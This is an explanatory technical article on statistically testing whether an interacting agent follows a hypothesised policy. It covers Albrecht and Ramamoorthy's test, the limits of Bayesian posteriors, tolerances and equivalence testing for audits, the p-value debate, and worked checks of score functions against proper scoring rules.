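# Testing During Interaction Whether an Agent Follows a Hypothesised Policy

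## The problem of checking a model of another agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a trading program, a household robot or a person at a keyboard. Agents that share an environment often do better if they can predict one another, so many use models of the others. Such a model uses what has happened so far to predict what another agent will do next. Game theorists were already working with models of this kind in the early 1950s, and most research since then has dealt with how to build them and how to plan with them. A narrower question is whether the other agent really behaves as the model predicts. Anyone relying on the model needs an answer while the interaction is still going on.

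A model of another agent can be wrong without any sign of trouble. *Learning to Distinguish Between Belief and Truth* (Albrecht, 2016) describes a robot playing rock-paper-scissors against a person who repeatedly cycles through rock, paper and scissors. The robot assumes that the person draws every move from one fixed distribution, which it estimates from past moves. The estimate settles at one third for each move, and further play only confirms it. Every reply then looks equally good to the robot, and its expected payoff is 0, whereas a robot with the right model would win every round.

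In *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, presented at the 31st Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) proposed treating the model as a hypothesis and testing it statistically as the other agent acts. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) gave a longer account in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2016, and set the test within a wider study of agents that hold beliefs about other agents. In June 2016 Albrecht spoke about the work in a colloquium series on robust and beneficial AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. In the abstract (MIRI, 2016), he argued that a robust agent must be able to construct models of others and to question whether those models are correct.

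### The setting

In each round of the interaction, every agent receives some information, and then all agents simultaneously choose one action each from a finite set. The observer is whoever runs the test. In the 2015 paper, the observer is one of the interacting agents, but it could equally be an operator or an outside auditor.

The history Hₜ is everything the observer has seen by the time the agent acts in round t, including past actions. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | Hₜ) to each available action a after every history Hₜ. (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call this a behaviour, and the journal version calls it a type.) Because a policy may depend on the whole history, an agent that learns, or that changes its strategy after a setback, still has a single policy. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest thinking of a policy as a black-box program.

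The agent follows a policy π that the observer does not know, and the observer hypothesises that this policy is π*. In each round, the observer can compute the probabilities that π* assigns to the agent's possible actions. It then sees only the action aₜ that the agent takes, not the probabilities that π assigned. It usually cannot estimate those probabilities by counting actions across repeats of the same situation, because the full history grows with every round and never repeats.

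### Where hypothesised policies come from

Many hypothesised policies are learned from the agent's own past actions. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) takes fictitious play as the archetype. In fictitious play, the observer records how often the agent has chosen each action and uses those frequencies as probabilities, as the rock-paper-scissors robot does. More capable versions make the frequencies depend on recent events, but a model that uses the last n observations, each with m possible values, may need up to mⁿ separate distributions. Finite automata, decision trees and neural networks are more compact, but each can express only certain kinds of policy, and the learning procedure does not show whether the agent's policy is one of them.

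Language models offer a new way to produce hypotheses. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to describe other agents' strategies in ordinary sentences, and reinforces the descriptions that predict behaviour correctly. To test such a description as a policy, an observer still has to derive action probabilities from it.

An observer may instead start from a set of complete candidate policies and weight each by how strongly it believes the agent follows that policy. Domain experts can write the candidates, or software can generate them from the task description or extract them from records of earlier interactions. The weighted average of the candidates' action probabilities is itself a policy, so the observer can test it as well as each candidate.

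In other cases the hypothesis comes from outside the interaction. An operator may have published a specification of how its agent chooses actions, or the observer may have a reference copy of the program that the agent is supposed to be, and can run it on the same history to get the action probabilities. These hypotheses are fixed before the first action. A learned model, by contrast, has usually been fitted to the same actions that the observer would check it against, so a good fit to them is weak evidence that the model is correct.

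### Belief and correctness

It might seem that an observer with a set of weighted candidates has no need of a separate test, because the weights already respond to evidence. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the belief in candidate θ after history Hₜ, as

Pr(θ | Hₜ) = L(Hₜ | θ) P(θ) / Σ L(Hₜ | θ′) P(θ′).

Here P(θ) is the initial belief in θ, and L(Hₜ | θ) is the likelihood, which in the standard form is the product of the probabilities θ assigns to the actions the agent took. The denominator sums over all the candidates, so the beliefs add up to one even if every candidate fits badly.

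Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the problem using an agent that plays L, R, L, R and so on. The observer has two candidate policies, one that always plays R and one that repeats L, R, R. Each predicts the agent correctly in only about half of the rounds. Because both candidates are deterministic, the first L rules out the one that always plays R, and the L in round 3 rules out the other. The formula for the standard posterior then becomes zero divided by zero, so the observer can at least see that it has failed.

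The warning disappears once the candidates allow for mistakes. If each makes its predicted move with probability 0.9 and the other move with probability 0.1, and the observer starts with equal belief in both, then belief in the L, R, R candidate is 0.9 after each of rounds 1 to 3 and 0.5 after each of rounds 4 to 6. This pattern repeats for as long as the game lasts. Over 60 rounds, each candidate mispredicts 30 moves, when it should mispredict only about 6. The observer's beliefs still make both candidates look credible, because dividing each likelihood by the sum of the two hides how small both have become.

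The point holds well beyond this example. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, observe that Bayesian updating can never give probability to a possibility that started with none. If the truth is one of those excluded possibilities, probability tends to concentrate on the candidates closest to it, as measured by likelihood, and even these may be far off. If several are equally close, probability can keep shifting among them forever. Adding a "none of the above" candidate does not easily fix this, because the observer would have to specify how probable the observed actions are under it, and that choice can substantially change the probabilities of all the other candidates.

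Albrecht and colleagues, extending a theorem from game theory, prove that the posterior's predictions still become arbitrarily accurate if the agent keeps to one policy, that policy is among the candidates, and every candidate starts with some positive belief. But the posterior cannot show whether the agent's policy is among the candidates, and if it isn't, the observer can do badly. In another of their examples, the observer's task is to choose the same action as the agent, which again plays L, R, L, R, but the observer's only hypothesis is R, L, R, L. The observer picks the wrong action in every round, although it calculates each time that the action will complete the task.

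### Five rounds of evidence

To judge a single hypothesis directly, the observer has to compare the other agent's actions with the probabilities the hypothesis gave them. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use an example to show why this is awkward. Two agents interact for five rounds, each choosing from actions 1, 2 and 3. Agent 1 is the observer, and the last three columns show the probabilities that its hypothesis π* gave to agent 2's actions.

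| Round | Agent 1 played | Agent 2 played | π* for action 1 | π* for action 2 | π* for action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If agent 2 had played action 1 in round 4, the observer could have rejected the hypothesis outright, because π* gave that action zero probability. But π* gave positive probability to every action that agent 2 actually played, so the observer cannot reject the hypothesis outright. This test is very weak, because it can never reject a hypothesis that gives every action positive probability in every round, whatever the agent does.

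The natural next step is to compute a score from the table and reject π* if the score falls below some threshold. Earlier work in game theory and multi-agent learning did this by comparing how often the agent chose each action with the probabilities predicted for it. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy see two difficulties. The first is that a score may fail to capture correctness. In the table, the hypothesised probabilities change from round to round, and overall frequencies don't reflect those changes. The rock-paper-scissors player is an extreme case, since a strict cycle matches the one-third model's frequencies perfectly.

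Their other difficulty is that no single threshold chosen by hand suits every hypothesis. A crude score might count the rounds in which agent 2 played an action that the hypothesis rated most likely. Under π*, agent 2 scores one out of five, for round 4 (in round 5 two actions tie, and either would count). An agent that followed π* would score 3.2 on average, but an agent that followed a hypothesis spreading its probability almost evenly over twenty actions would average only about 0.25.

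Statistical hypothesis testing takes the threshold from the hypothesis. The null hypothesis is that the agent's true policy equals the hypothesised one, π = π*. The observer summarises the evidence in one number, the test statistic, and works out how that number would vary if the null hypothesis were true. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. With the hit count as the test statistic, an agent that followed π* would score no hits with probability 0.0048 and exactly one with probability 0.0496, so the p-value of agent 2's single hit is about 0.054.

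Before looking at the data, the observer fixes a significance level α, the probability it is willing to accept of rejecting a true null hypothesis. It rejects the hypothesis when the p-value falls below α. Agent 2's p-value is just above the common level of 0.05 and well above 0.01, the level in most of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's experiments, so the observer does not reject the hypothesis at either level. The meaning of α does not depend on which score the observer uses.

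Passing the test may be very weak evidence that the agent follows π*, though. A test's power against another policy is the probability that it rejects π* when the agent follows that other policy. Suppose agent 2 instead picked evenly among the actions that π* allowed. At the 0.05 level, the hit-count test rejects π* only if there are no hits. This would happen about 5% of the time with this agent, so the test's power against its policy is only about 5%. Gelman and Shalizi argue more generally that a high p-value supports a model only to the extent that a false model would probably have produced a lower one.

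In its six principles on p-values, the American Statistical Association warns that a p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, that it does not measure the size of an effect, and that decisions should not rest only on whether it passes a threshold (Retraction Watch, 2016). Albrecht and Ramamoorthy similarly regard their test as one part of a larger process for judging a hypothesis. An observer that keeps rejecting π* might construct a new hypothesis or fall back on a cautious plan such as maximin, which maximises its worst-case payoff.

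### Model criticism and model selection

Statisticians use the term model criticism for testing whether a model could have generated the observed data. Model selection instead compares two or more models to find which fits the data best. For the L, R, L, R agent, selection can rank the two candidate models but cannot show that both are wrong. Criticism tests each candidate separately and, given enough rounds, rejects both.

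Gelman and Shalizi, who use Bayesian methods themselves, defend testing a model without a rival, although some Bayesian statisticians have held that such tests have no place in their framework. They give the example of Newtonian mechanics. By 1900 there were enough anomalies to show that some part of it had to change, although nobody yet had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. They concede that every model in social science is false, so a test with enough data will reject any of them, but they value testing because it shows how a model fails. This concession matters less when π* is a reference copy of a program, because such a hypothesis can be exactly true.

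Older methods of model criticism do not apply directly to interacting agents. They usually assume that the data are independent draws from one distribution. Identity testing, a related method that tests whether a given random process produced a sequence, drops that assumption but requires the process's statistical properties to stay the same over time. An agent that responds to what others do may meet neither condition. In the five-round table, the hypothesised distribution is different in every round, and the observer has only one action from each.

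## What the null hypothesis claims

Written as π = π*, the null hypothesis looks like a claim about the agent's whole policy, including what it would do after histories that never occur. But an interaction produces only one history, and only the actions along that history can count for or against the claim. What the observer can actually test is narrower:

π(a | Hₜ) = π*(a | Hₜ) for every action a and every round t,

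where H₁, H₂ and so on are the histories that the interaction reaches. The agent may take any action that π* allows, as long as it chose with the right probabilities. The person who cycles through rock, paper and scissors therefore violates the one-third hypothesis in every round, because after any given history one move has probability 1.

### Histories that never occur

Two policies that agree along the path of the interaction satisfy the same null hypothesis, however much they differ elsewhere. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with two actions, C and D. The agent plays C as long as the observer played C in the previous round. If the observer plays D, the agent switches with probability λ to playing D forever. The observer considers two policies, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.5. If the observer never plays D, the two policies produce identical behaviour.

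Playing D helps only a little. If the agent switches immediately, that round favours λ = 0.5 over λ = 0.1 by five to one, and later rounds cannot change this ratio because both policies now play D with certainty. An observer that began with equal belief in the two policies therefore keeps a belief of 5/6 in λ = 0.5 for the rest of the game, even though it predicts every later move correctly.

This does no harm to an observer that only wants to predict the agent on the present path, but it matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know how the agent would behave in an emergency that has not yet happened. Passing the test gives no evidence about that behaviour unless someone steers the interaction into such a situation.

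### Drawing a policy once or mixing every round

An agent may randomise before the interaction starts instead of during it. For example, an agent could toss a fair coin before round 1 to choose between two programs, X and Y, and then run the chosen program throughout. In every round, X plays action A with probability 0.8 and Y plays it with probability 0.2; otherwise they play B. The agent's probability of playing A in both of the first two rounds is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34.

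Another agent has no programs to choose from. It plays A or B with equal probability in round 1 and repeats its first action in round 2 with probability 0.68, so it too plays A twice with probability 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. The figure of 0.68 comes from applying Bayes' rule to the first agent. After one A, the probability that the first agent is running X is 0.8, so its next action is A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

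| Actions in rounds 1 and 2 | Draws X or Y once | Repeats with probability 0.68 | Redraws X or Y every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| A, B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| B, A | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| B, B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The general result, proved by the game theorist Harold Kuhn in 1953, is that choosing a complete plan at random before play is equivalent to randomising separately at each decision, provided the player never forgets what it knew or did earlier (perfect recall). *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) extends the theorem to continuous sets of actions. Memory matters here too, because a hypothesised policy defined on the full history can express the 0.68 only by using past actions.

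If the agent draws one of the observer's candidate policies at the start, with probabilities equal to the observer's initial beliefs, its policy is exactly the belief-weighted average of the candidates. The observer therefore does not need to decide whether the agent drew one policy at the start or mixes them as it goes.

Redrawing every round is a different policy, as the last column shows, and the observer can tell it apart given enough rounds. Albrecht and colleagues describe an agent that redraws each round between a type that always plays A and a type that always plays B. Once both actions have appeared, the standard posterior is undefined, as with the L, R, L, R agent. The null hypothesis that the agent plays A or B with equal probability after every history still describes it correctly.

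### Actions with probability zero

In the five-round example, a single action with probability zero under π* would have been enough to reject the hypothesis. Such a rejection cannot be a false alarm. If π* is deterministic, every action but one has probability zero in each round, so the observer can compare each action with the predicted one and reject at the first mismatch. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore regard statistical analysis as unnecessary in this case.

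The test depends on whether the hypothesis is deterministic, not on whether the agent is. If the agent follows a fixed script but π* gives probability to several actions, each scripted action may still be possible under π*, so the observer must again weigh evidence.

A zero is a strong claim, so the observer should check that there are good grounds for it. A model learned from 200 past actions may give an action probability zero merely because the agent hasn't taken it yet. If the observer replaces the zero with 0.001, a faithful agent would take the action about once in a thousand rounds, so a single occurrence in a long interaction is only weak evidence against π*. Zeros also need special treatment in tests that divide an action's probability under some alternative policy by its probability under π*, because the ratio becomes infinite. When Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) bound the expected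 time to detection for such a test in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, they assume that π* gives positive probability to every action the alternative might take.

### Information the observer lacks

In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's setting, each agent receives a signal in every round, and part of it may be private. The agent's policy can respond to its private signals, but the observer has to compute π* from its own history. They therefore assume that the agent's private information is a deterministic function of the observer's history. For instance, if the agent has private payoffs, the observer can include a guess about them in the hypothesis. If the private signal is instead random given what the observer knows, the hypothesised action probabilities are random too. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy exclude this case, although they call it an important extension,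 especially for robotics.

An observer can still state a testable null in such a case by averaging over what it cannot see:

π*(a | Hₜ) = Σₛ Pr(s | Hₜ) π*(a | Hₜ, s),

where s is the agent's private information. Suppose a card player bets exactly when its hand is strong, and 30% of hands are strong. If the dealer deals a new hand each round, then from the outside the player bets with probability 0.3 every time. If the player keeps one hand throughout, its first bet gives the hand away, and every later bet has probability 1.

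The averaged null is a claim about the cards as well as the player, so the observer may reject it because the deck was unusual. It also doesn't specify whether the player uses its cards, which an auditor may care about. With a new hand each round, a player that bets at random 30% of the time satisfies the same null as one that bets only on strong hands. Similarly, an auditor who wants to know whether a trading program exploits confidential information has to obtain that information and add it to the history.

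### Allowing small deviations

Suppose π* gives action A probability 0.5 in every round, and the agent plays it with probability 0.51. A standard two-sided test on the frequency of A, at the 0.05 level, rejects with probability about 6% after 100 rounds, about one half after 10,000, and practically 1 after a million. The probability rises only because the observer has collected more data, since the agent's behaviour is the same throughout. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, trace the complaint that a difference can be statistically significant but practically irrelevant to Joseph Berkson's work in 1938. Gelman and Shalizi mention the statistical folklore that the chi-squared statistic, a common measure of misfit, is ultimately a measure of sample size.

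*Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole et al., 2025) describes the same difficulty in particle physics. Physicists compare collider data with the Standard Model's predictions, but the simulators that produce those predictions rely on approximations. Rejecting the predicted distribution may therefore reflect a flaw in the simulator rather than new physics. An observer with a learned model of an agent faces much the same problem.

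The remedy is a tolerance, the size of deviation that the observer agrees to ignore. The observer chooses a distance d between policies and a tolerance ε₀, and replaces the exact null with

d(π, π*) ≤ ε₀.

This null is composite, meaning that many policies satisfy it. The test must keep the probability of false rejection at or below α for each of them. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) notes that statisticians have long recommended composite nulls over exact ones.

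For a single round, a natural distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. If there are two actions and the policies give the first one probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51, the distance is 0.01. Over a whole interaction, the observer must also choose how to combine the distances from each round. An agent that follows π* in 999 rounds and takes an action π* never takes in the thousandth has an average distance of only 0.001, but a maximum distance of 1. An average suits an observer worried about gradual loss of predictive accuracy, but it would be a poor choice for an auditor looking for rare sabotage.

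A tolerance can make real deviations harder to detect. Kania and colleagues ask how far a deviation must exceed the tolerance ε₀ before any test can reliably detect it. They cite a result for n independent draws from a distribution over k outcomes, with total variation as the distance. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the required gap is about k^¼/√n while ε₀ is below about 1/√n, the same as for an exact null. The gap grows to √k/√n as ε₀ rises to about √(k/n). With 16 actions, the larger gap is twice the smaller one, so the observer needs about four times as many rounds to detect the same excess. With 10,000 possible outcomes, the observer needs about a hundred times as many. These figures are only a guide, because actions in an interaction are not independent draws from one distribution.

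Some gap is unavoidable because deviations just outside the tolerance could take arbitrarily long to detect. Gauthier and colleagues therefore build a margin into their test for equilibrium play.

The exact null may be adequate in short interactions. Berger and Sellke concede that exact nulls are rarely realistic, but argue that they often closely approximate a small interval. In the example above, the standard error of the observed frequency after 100 rounds is 0.05, five times a tolerance of 0.01. After 10,000 rounds it is 0.005, half the tolerance, so including the tolerance makes a substantial difference to the test.

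### Reversing the burden of proof

With 100 rounds of data, an agent that plays A with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5 passes the frequency test about four times in five, so passing is weak evidence of compliance. Passing is even easier with less data, which is a problem for audits because an operator with something to hide would do best to supply as few records as possible.

An auditor who has to certify compliance should therefore make non-compliance the null hypothesis. Statisticians call this equivalence testing, and clinical researchers use it to show that two treatments have practically the same effect. The null becomes d(π, π*) ≥ Δ, where Δ is the tolerance, also called the equivalence margin. Rejecting the null means certifying the agent, and α limits the probability of certifying an agent that deviates by Δ or more. If the operator supplies too little data to reject the null, the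 agent is not certified.

Suppose the agent plays A with a fixed but unknown probability, π* sets this probability at 0.5, and Δ is 0.05. At the 0.05 level, the usual procedure certifies the agent only if the 90% confidence interval for its probability lies entirely between 0.45 and 0.55. If the agent plays A in exactly 50 of 100 rounds, the interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.58, so the auditor cannot certify the agent. Even with an even split, the auditor needs about 270 rounds. No amount of data would certify that the probability is exactly 0.5, because any finite record is compatible with a small enough deviation.

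Justifying the margin is a long-standing problem. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, note that drug regulators still expect researchers to fix the margin in advance, although there is rarely an objective basis for choosing it. They propose instead reporting the smallest margin that the data support, an upper confidence limit on the deviation. In the example, this would be about 0.08 after 100 evenly split rounds and 0.03 after 1,000. Anyone relying on the audit can then calculate the worst loss that a deviation of that size would cause.

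Critics reply that such a margin is only exploratory, because the data used to set it will always pass, while an identical repeat of the experiment would pass only half the time. Koobs and Koning answer that a procedure should be judged by how useful it is to decision-makers, and that an upper limit on the deviation is more useful to them than a yes-or-no result at a margin nobody can defend. Their answer is persuasive for an auditor advising several clients with different stakes, but a regulator that must either license an agent or refuse still needs a cut-off.

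The example relies on the assumption that the agent has one fixed probability of playing A. If the agent's policy could be anything, useful certification would be impossible, because drawing once is equivalent to mixing every round. Let π* be a fair coin toss in every round. An agent could toss all its coins before round 1 and then play through the resulting list. Each list is a deterministic policy at distance 0.5 from π* in every round, so a valid test certifies an agent playing that list with probability at most α. But no observer can distinguish an agent that draws its list by fair tosses from one that follows π*. The test therefore also certifies a compliant agent with probability at most α, however long it runs. To get a useful certificate, the auditor has to limit the claim, either to particular kinds of policy or to a measurable quantity such as the long-run frequency of a given action.

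### The dispute over p-values

Statisticians disagree about whether a p-value is a sensible way to judge any such null. George Box defended significance tests as a tool for criticising models. Box (1982) describes scientists as alternating between criticism and estimation. Estimation assumes the model is right and works out its unknown quantities, a problem he thought Bayesian methods solved completely. Bayesian methods can also compare the plausibility of several models, but Box thought the essential part of criticism must rest on how often the model would produce data like those observed.

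*Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) factors a model into a predictive distribution for the data, which is used to criticise the model, and a posterior distribution for the unknowns, which is used to estimate them. In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, Bailey and Box (1980) conclude that posterior inferences are appropriate only after the predictive check has failed to discredit the model.

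Berger and Sellke object that p-values greatly exaggerate the evidence against an exact null. They consider data from a normal distribution, with a prior probability of one half that its mean has exactly the hypothesised value. For a p-value of 0.05, they show that the posterior probability of the null is at least 0.30 if the rest of the prior is symmetric about the hypothesised value and decreases away from it. With one conventional prior, it is 0.52 after 50 observations and 0.82 after 1,000, so a significant result can favour the null. They argue that this happens mainly because a p-value replaces the observed result with the vaguer information that the result was at least this extreme. That includes far more extreme results, which would have been much stronger evidence but did not occur.

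Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, attribute the conflict to the prior. (This is Roger Berger, not Sellke's co-author James Berger.) For a null such as "the mean is zero or less", they show that the smallest posterior probability of the null, over each of several broad classes of impartial priors, is no larger than the p-value. The conflict appears when half the prior probability is placed on a single point, which they do not regard as impartial. *P-values overstate the evidence against the null* (2016) agrees and adds that significance testers have good reason to reject priors that turn a highly significant result into evidence for the null. However, James Berger (2003) notes that the same disagreement arises when the null is a small interval, so adding a small tolerance does not resolve it.

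How an observer should interpret a small p-value depends largely on where π* came from. If π* is a reference copy of the agent's program, exact equality may well deserve a prior probability of one half or more. Berger and Sellke's warning then applies in full, and a single p-value of 0.04 is a weak basis for accusing an operator of swapping the program. If π* is a learned model, hardly anyone would give exact equality that much credence. Casella and Berger's objection to the prior then has more force, but a small p-value mostly confirms that the model is imperfect, which the observer already knew.

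Gelman and Shalizi accept that p-values can drastically overstate the evidence against a null. They test to learn how a model fails, so they advise choosing a test statistic sensitive to the errors that would undermine the conclusions the analyst wants to draw. An observer planning around a model of another agent might therefore test most carefully the predictions its plan depends on.

*Comment* (2008), part of a debate on checking hierarchical models, takes the same view. It gives up the aim of rejecting true models at a fixed rate, on the grounds that the analyst already knows the model is wrong. That works for a statistician who examines plots and revises the model by hand, but software that monitors an agent unattended and raises alarms still needs a known false alarm rate.

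## How score functions compare actions with a policy

A score function takes the agent's actions so far and the probabilities that π* gave in each round, and returns a single number. The hit count in the five-round example is one such function. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy leave the choice of function to the user, and that choice largely determines which false hypotheses the test can reject.

### Other meanings of "score"

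In forecasting, a scoring rule measures how well a probability forecast matches the outcome, for example a forecast of a 70% chance of rain on a day that turned out dry. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, warn that people often shorten "scoring rule" to "score", which can cause confusion. Averaging a scoring rule over the rounds of an interaction gives a score function.

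Elsewhere in statistics, the score is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a model's parameters. C. R. Rao's score test uses this gradient. Suppose π* gives action A probability 0.5 in every round, and the agent plays A in 60 of 100 rounds. For probability p, the log-likelihood is 60 log p + 40 log(1 − p), and its slope at p = 0.5 is 60/0.5 − 40/0.5 = 40. If π* were correct, the slope would average zero with a standard deviation of 20, so the observed slope is two standard deviations above zero. Rao's test needs a family of policies around π* with a parameter to vary, whereas a score function needs only π* itself. From here on, "score" means the value of a score function.

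### Three scores from 2015

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use three score functions in their experiments. All three take values between 0 and 1, and higher values are meant to indicate better agreement. In the formulas, pₜ(a) stands for π*(a | Hₜ), the hypothesised probability of action a in round t, and n is the number of rounds so far.

z₁ divides the probability of the action the agent took by the largest probability in that round, and averages over rounds:

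z₁ = (1/n) Σₜ pₜ(aₜ) / maxₐ pₜ(a).

An agent that always plays the most likely action scores 1.

z₂ compares the probability of the action taken with the probability of an action b drawn from π*:

z₂ = (1/n) Σₜ [1 − Σ_b pₜ(b) |pₜ(aₜ) − pₜ(b)|].

This score is high when the action was about as probable as the actions π* typically produces, so a likely action can score lower than an unlikely one. For example, if π* gives one action probability 0.4 and six others 0.1 each, the first scores 0.82 and the others score 0.88 each.

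z₃ ignores the order of events. It compares fₐ, the fraction of rounds in which the agent played a, with p̄ₐ, the average of the probabilities that π* gave to a:

z₃ = Σₐ min(fₐ, p̄ₐ).

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their absolute difference, so z₃ equals 1 − ½ Σₐ |fₐ − p̄ₐ|. This is 1 minus the total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the average hypothesised probabilities.

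z₁ and z₂ are additive scores, because each is an average of one term per round. The table gives their terms for the five-round example, beside the average that an agent following π* would earn in the same round.

| Round | Action played | Its probability | z₁ term | Expected z₁ term | z₂ term | Expected z₂ term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.767 | 0.640 | 0.820 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.820 | 0.868 |
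| 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.286 | 0.771 | 0.640 | 0.772 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.867 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.840 | 0.936 |
| Mean | | | 0.470 | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.860 |

In round 1, for example, π* gives the actions probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Dividing each by 0.6 gives z₁ terms of 0.5, 0.167 and 1, so the expected term for a faithful agent is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.167 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.767.

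Agent 2 played the three actions with frequencies 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, while the average hypothesised probabilities are 0.32, 0.22 and 0.46. The score z₃ adds the smaller of the two values for each action, which gives 0.2 + 0.22 + 0.4 = 0.82. An agent that follows the hypothesised policy would score only 0.767 on average over these five rounds, because frequencies from just five rounds can rarely match the average probabilities closely.

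On the same evidence, z₁ is far below its expected value, z₂ is somewhat below, and z₃ is slightly above. Agent 2 mostly chose actions that had low probability under π* at the time, but over the five rounds each action occurred roughly as often as π* predicted.

### Checking the claims of consistency

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest a minimum requirement for a score. They call it consistent if, when the actions really come from π*, no rival hypothesis π′ has a higher expected score than π* does:

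E[z(a, π*)] ≥ E[z(a, π′)] for every π′, with the actions a drawn from π*.

This must hold for every π* and every number of rounds. A score is perfect if, in addition, π* is the only policy that reaches the maximum. They state that z₁ and z₃ are generally consistent, that z₂ is consistent when there are two actions but not necessarily when there are more, and that none of the three is perfect.

The claim about z₁ can be checked with one round of arithmetic:

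1. Let the true policy be the one from round 1, with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. As computed above, its expected z₁ is 0.767.
2. Take as the rival a uniform hypothesis, which gives each action probability 1/3.
3. Score each possible action against the rival. Its probability is 1/3 and the largest probability is also 1/3, so the term is 1 whichever action the agent takes.
4. Compare the two. The rival's expected score of 1 exceeds the true policy's 0.767, so z₁ is not consistent.

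Longer interactions do not help, because the uniform rival gets z₁ = 1 on every sequence of actions. The true policy can match this only if it is uniform over the actions it allows in each round.

z₂ also fails against the uniform rival, even with two actions. Its probabilities are all equal, so the difference inside the formula is always zero and the rival's score is always 1. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the z₂ terms are 0.92 and 0.28, and the true policy's expected score is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.856.

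z₃ fails for a different reason. After a single round, the observed frequency is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others, so z₃ is simply the hypothesised probability of that action. With true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the true policy expects 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A rival that gives the first action probability 1 expects 0.9. If the same probabilities apply for five rounds, the rival still leads by 0.900 to 0.882. In longer interactions the problem fades. With two actions, the best rival is one that predicts the median frequency instead of the mean, and the median count is always within one of the mean count.

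z₁ still fails the definition even if it was meant the other way round, with the hypothesis fixed and the agent varying, because the agent with the highest expected z₁ is then one that always plays the most likely action under the hypothesis. Albrecht and colleagues repeat the formulas and claims unchanged in the journal version, and a search of arXiv found no correction to either paper.

The error undermines Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's advice on choosing a score function, but it does not invalidate the test. They describe consistency as a design guideline that their analysis does not formally require. The false alarm rate depends on comparing the observed score with scores of actions drawn from π*, and the observer can make that comparison with any score function.

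### Proper scoring rules

Meteorologists faced the same design problem in the middle of the twentieth century. As Waghmare and Ziegel recount, Glenn Brier looked in 1950 for a way of grading forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by stating the probabilities they really believe, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives a lower expected score. (Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties, so they speak of minimising. Both conventions are common.)

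A proper rule, averaged over rounds, gives a consistent score. The standard reference is *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2007). It shows that the "linear score", which is the probability given to the outcome, is improper despite its intuitive appeal. A forecaster gains from it by exaggerating the most likely outcomes. After one round, z₃ is exactly the linear score. With z₁, a forecaster gains by flattening the probabilities instead.

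z₁ can be fixed by dividing the probability of the outcome by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities, instead of by the largest probability. The result is the spherical score, which Gneiting and Raftery list as strictly proper. In the round 1 example, the true policy's expected score is now 0.678 and the uniform rival's is 0.577. The hit count also needs a fix, because a uniform hypothesis scores a hit in every round if every action tied for most likely counts as a full hit. Sharing one hit among the tied actions gives the zero-one score, which is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which actions are most likely.

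The quadratic score, also known as the Brier score, makes it easy to see why strict propriety works. For hypothesised probabilities p and an action a, Gneiting and Raftery write it as

S(p, a) = 2p(a) − Σ_b p(b)² − 1.

Suppose the agent's true probabilities are q. The expected score is then 2 Σ_b q(b)p(b) − Σ_b p(b)² − 1, and completing the square turns this into

Σ_b q(b)² − 1 − Σ_b [p(b) − q(b)]².

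Only the last sum depends on the hypothesis. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so only the true probabilities maximise the expected score. Over many rounds, the expected score falls short of its maximum by the average squared distance between the hypothesised and true probabilities.

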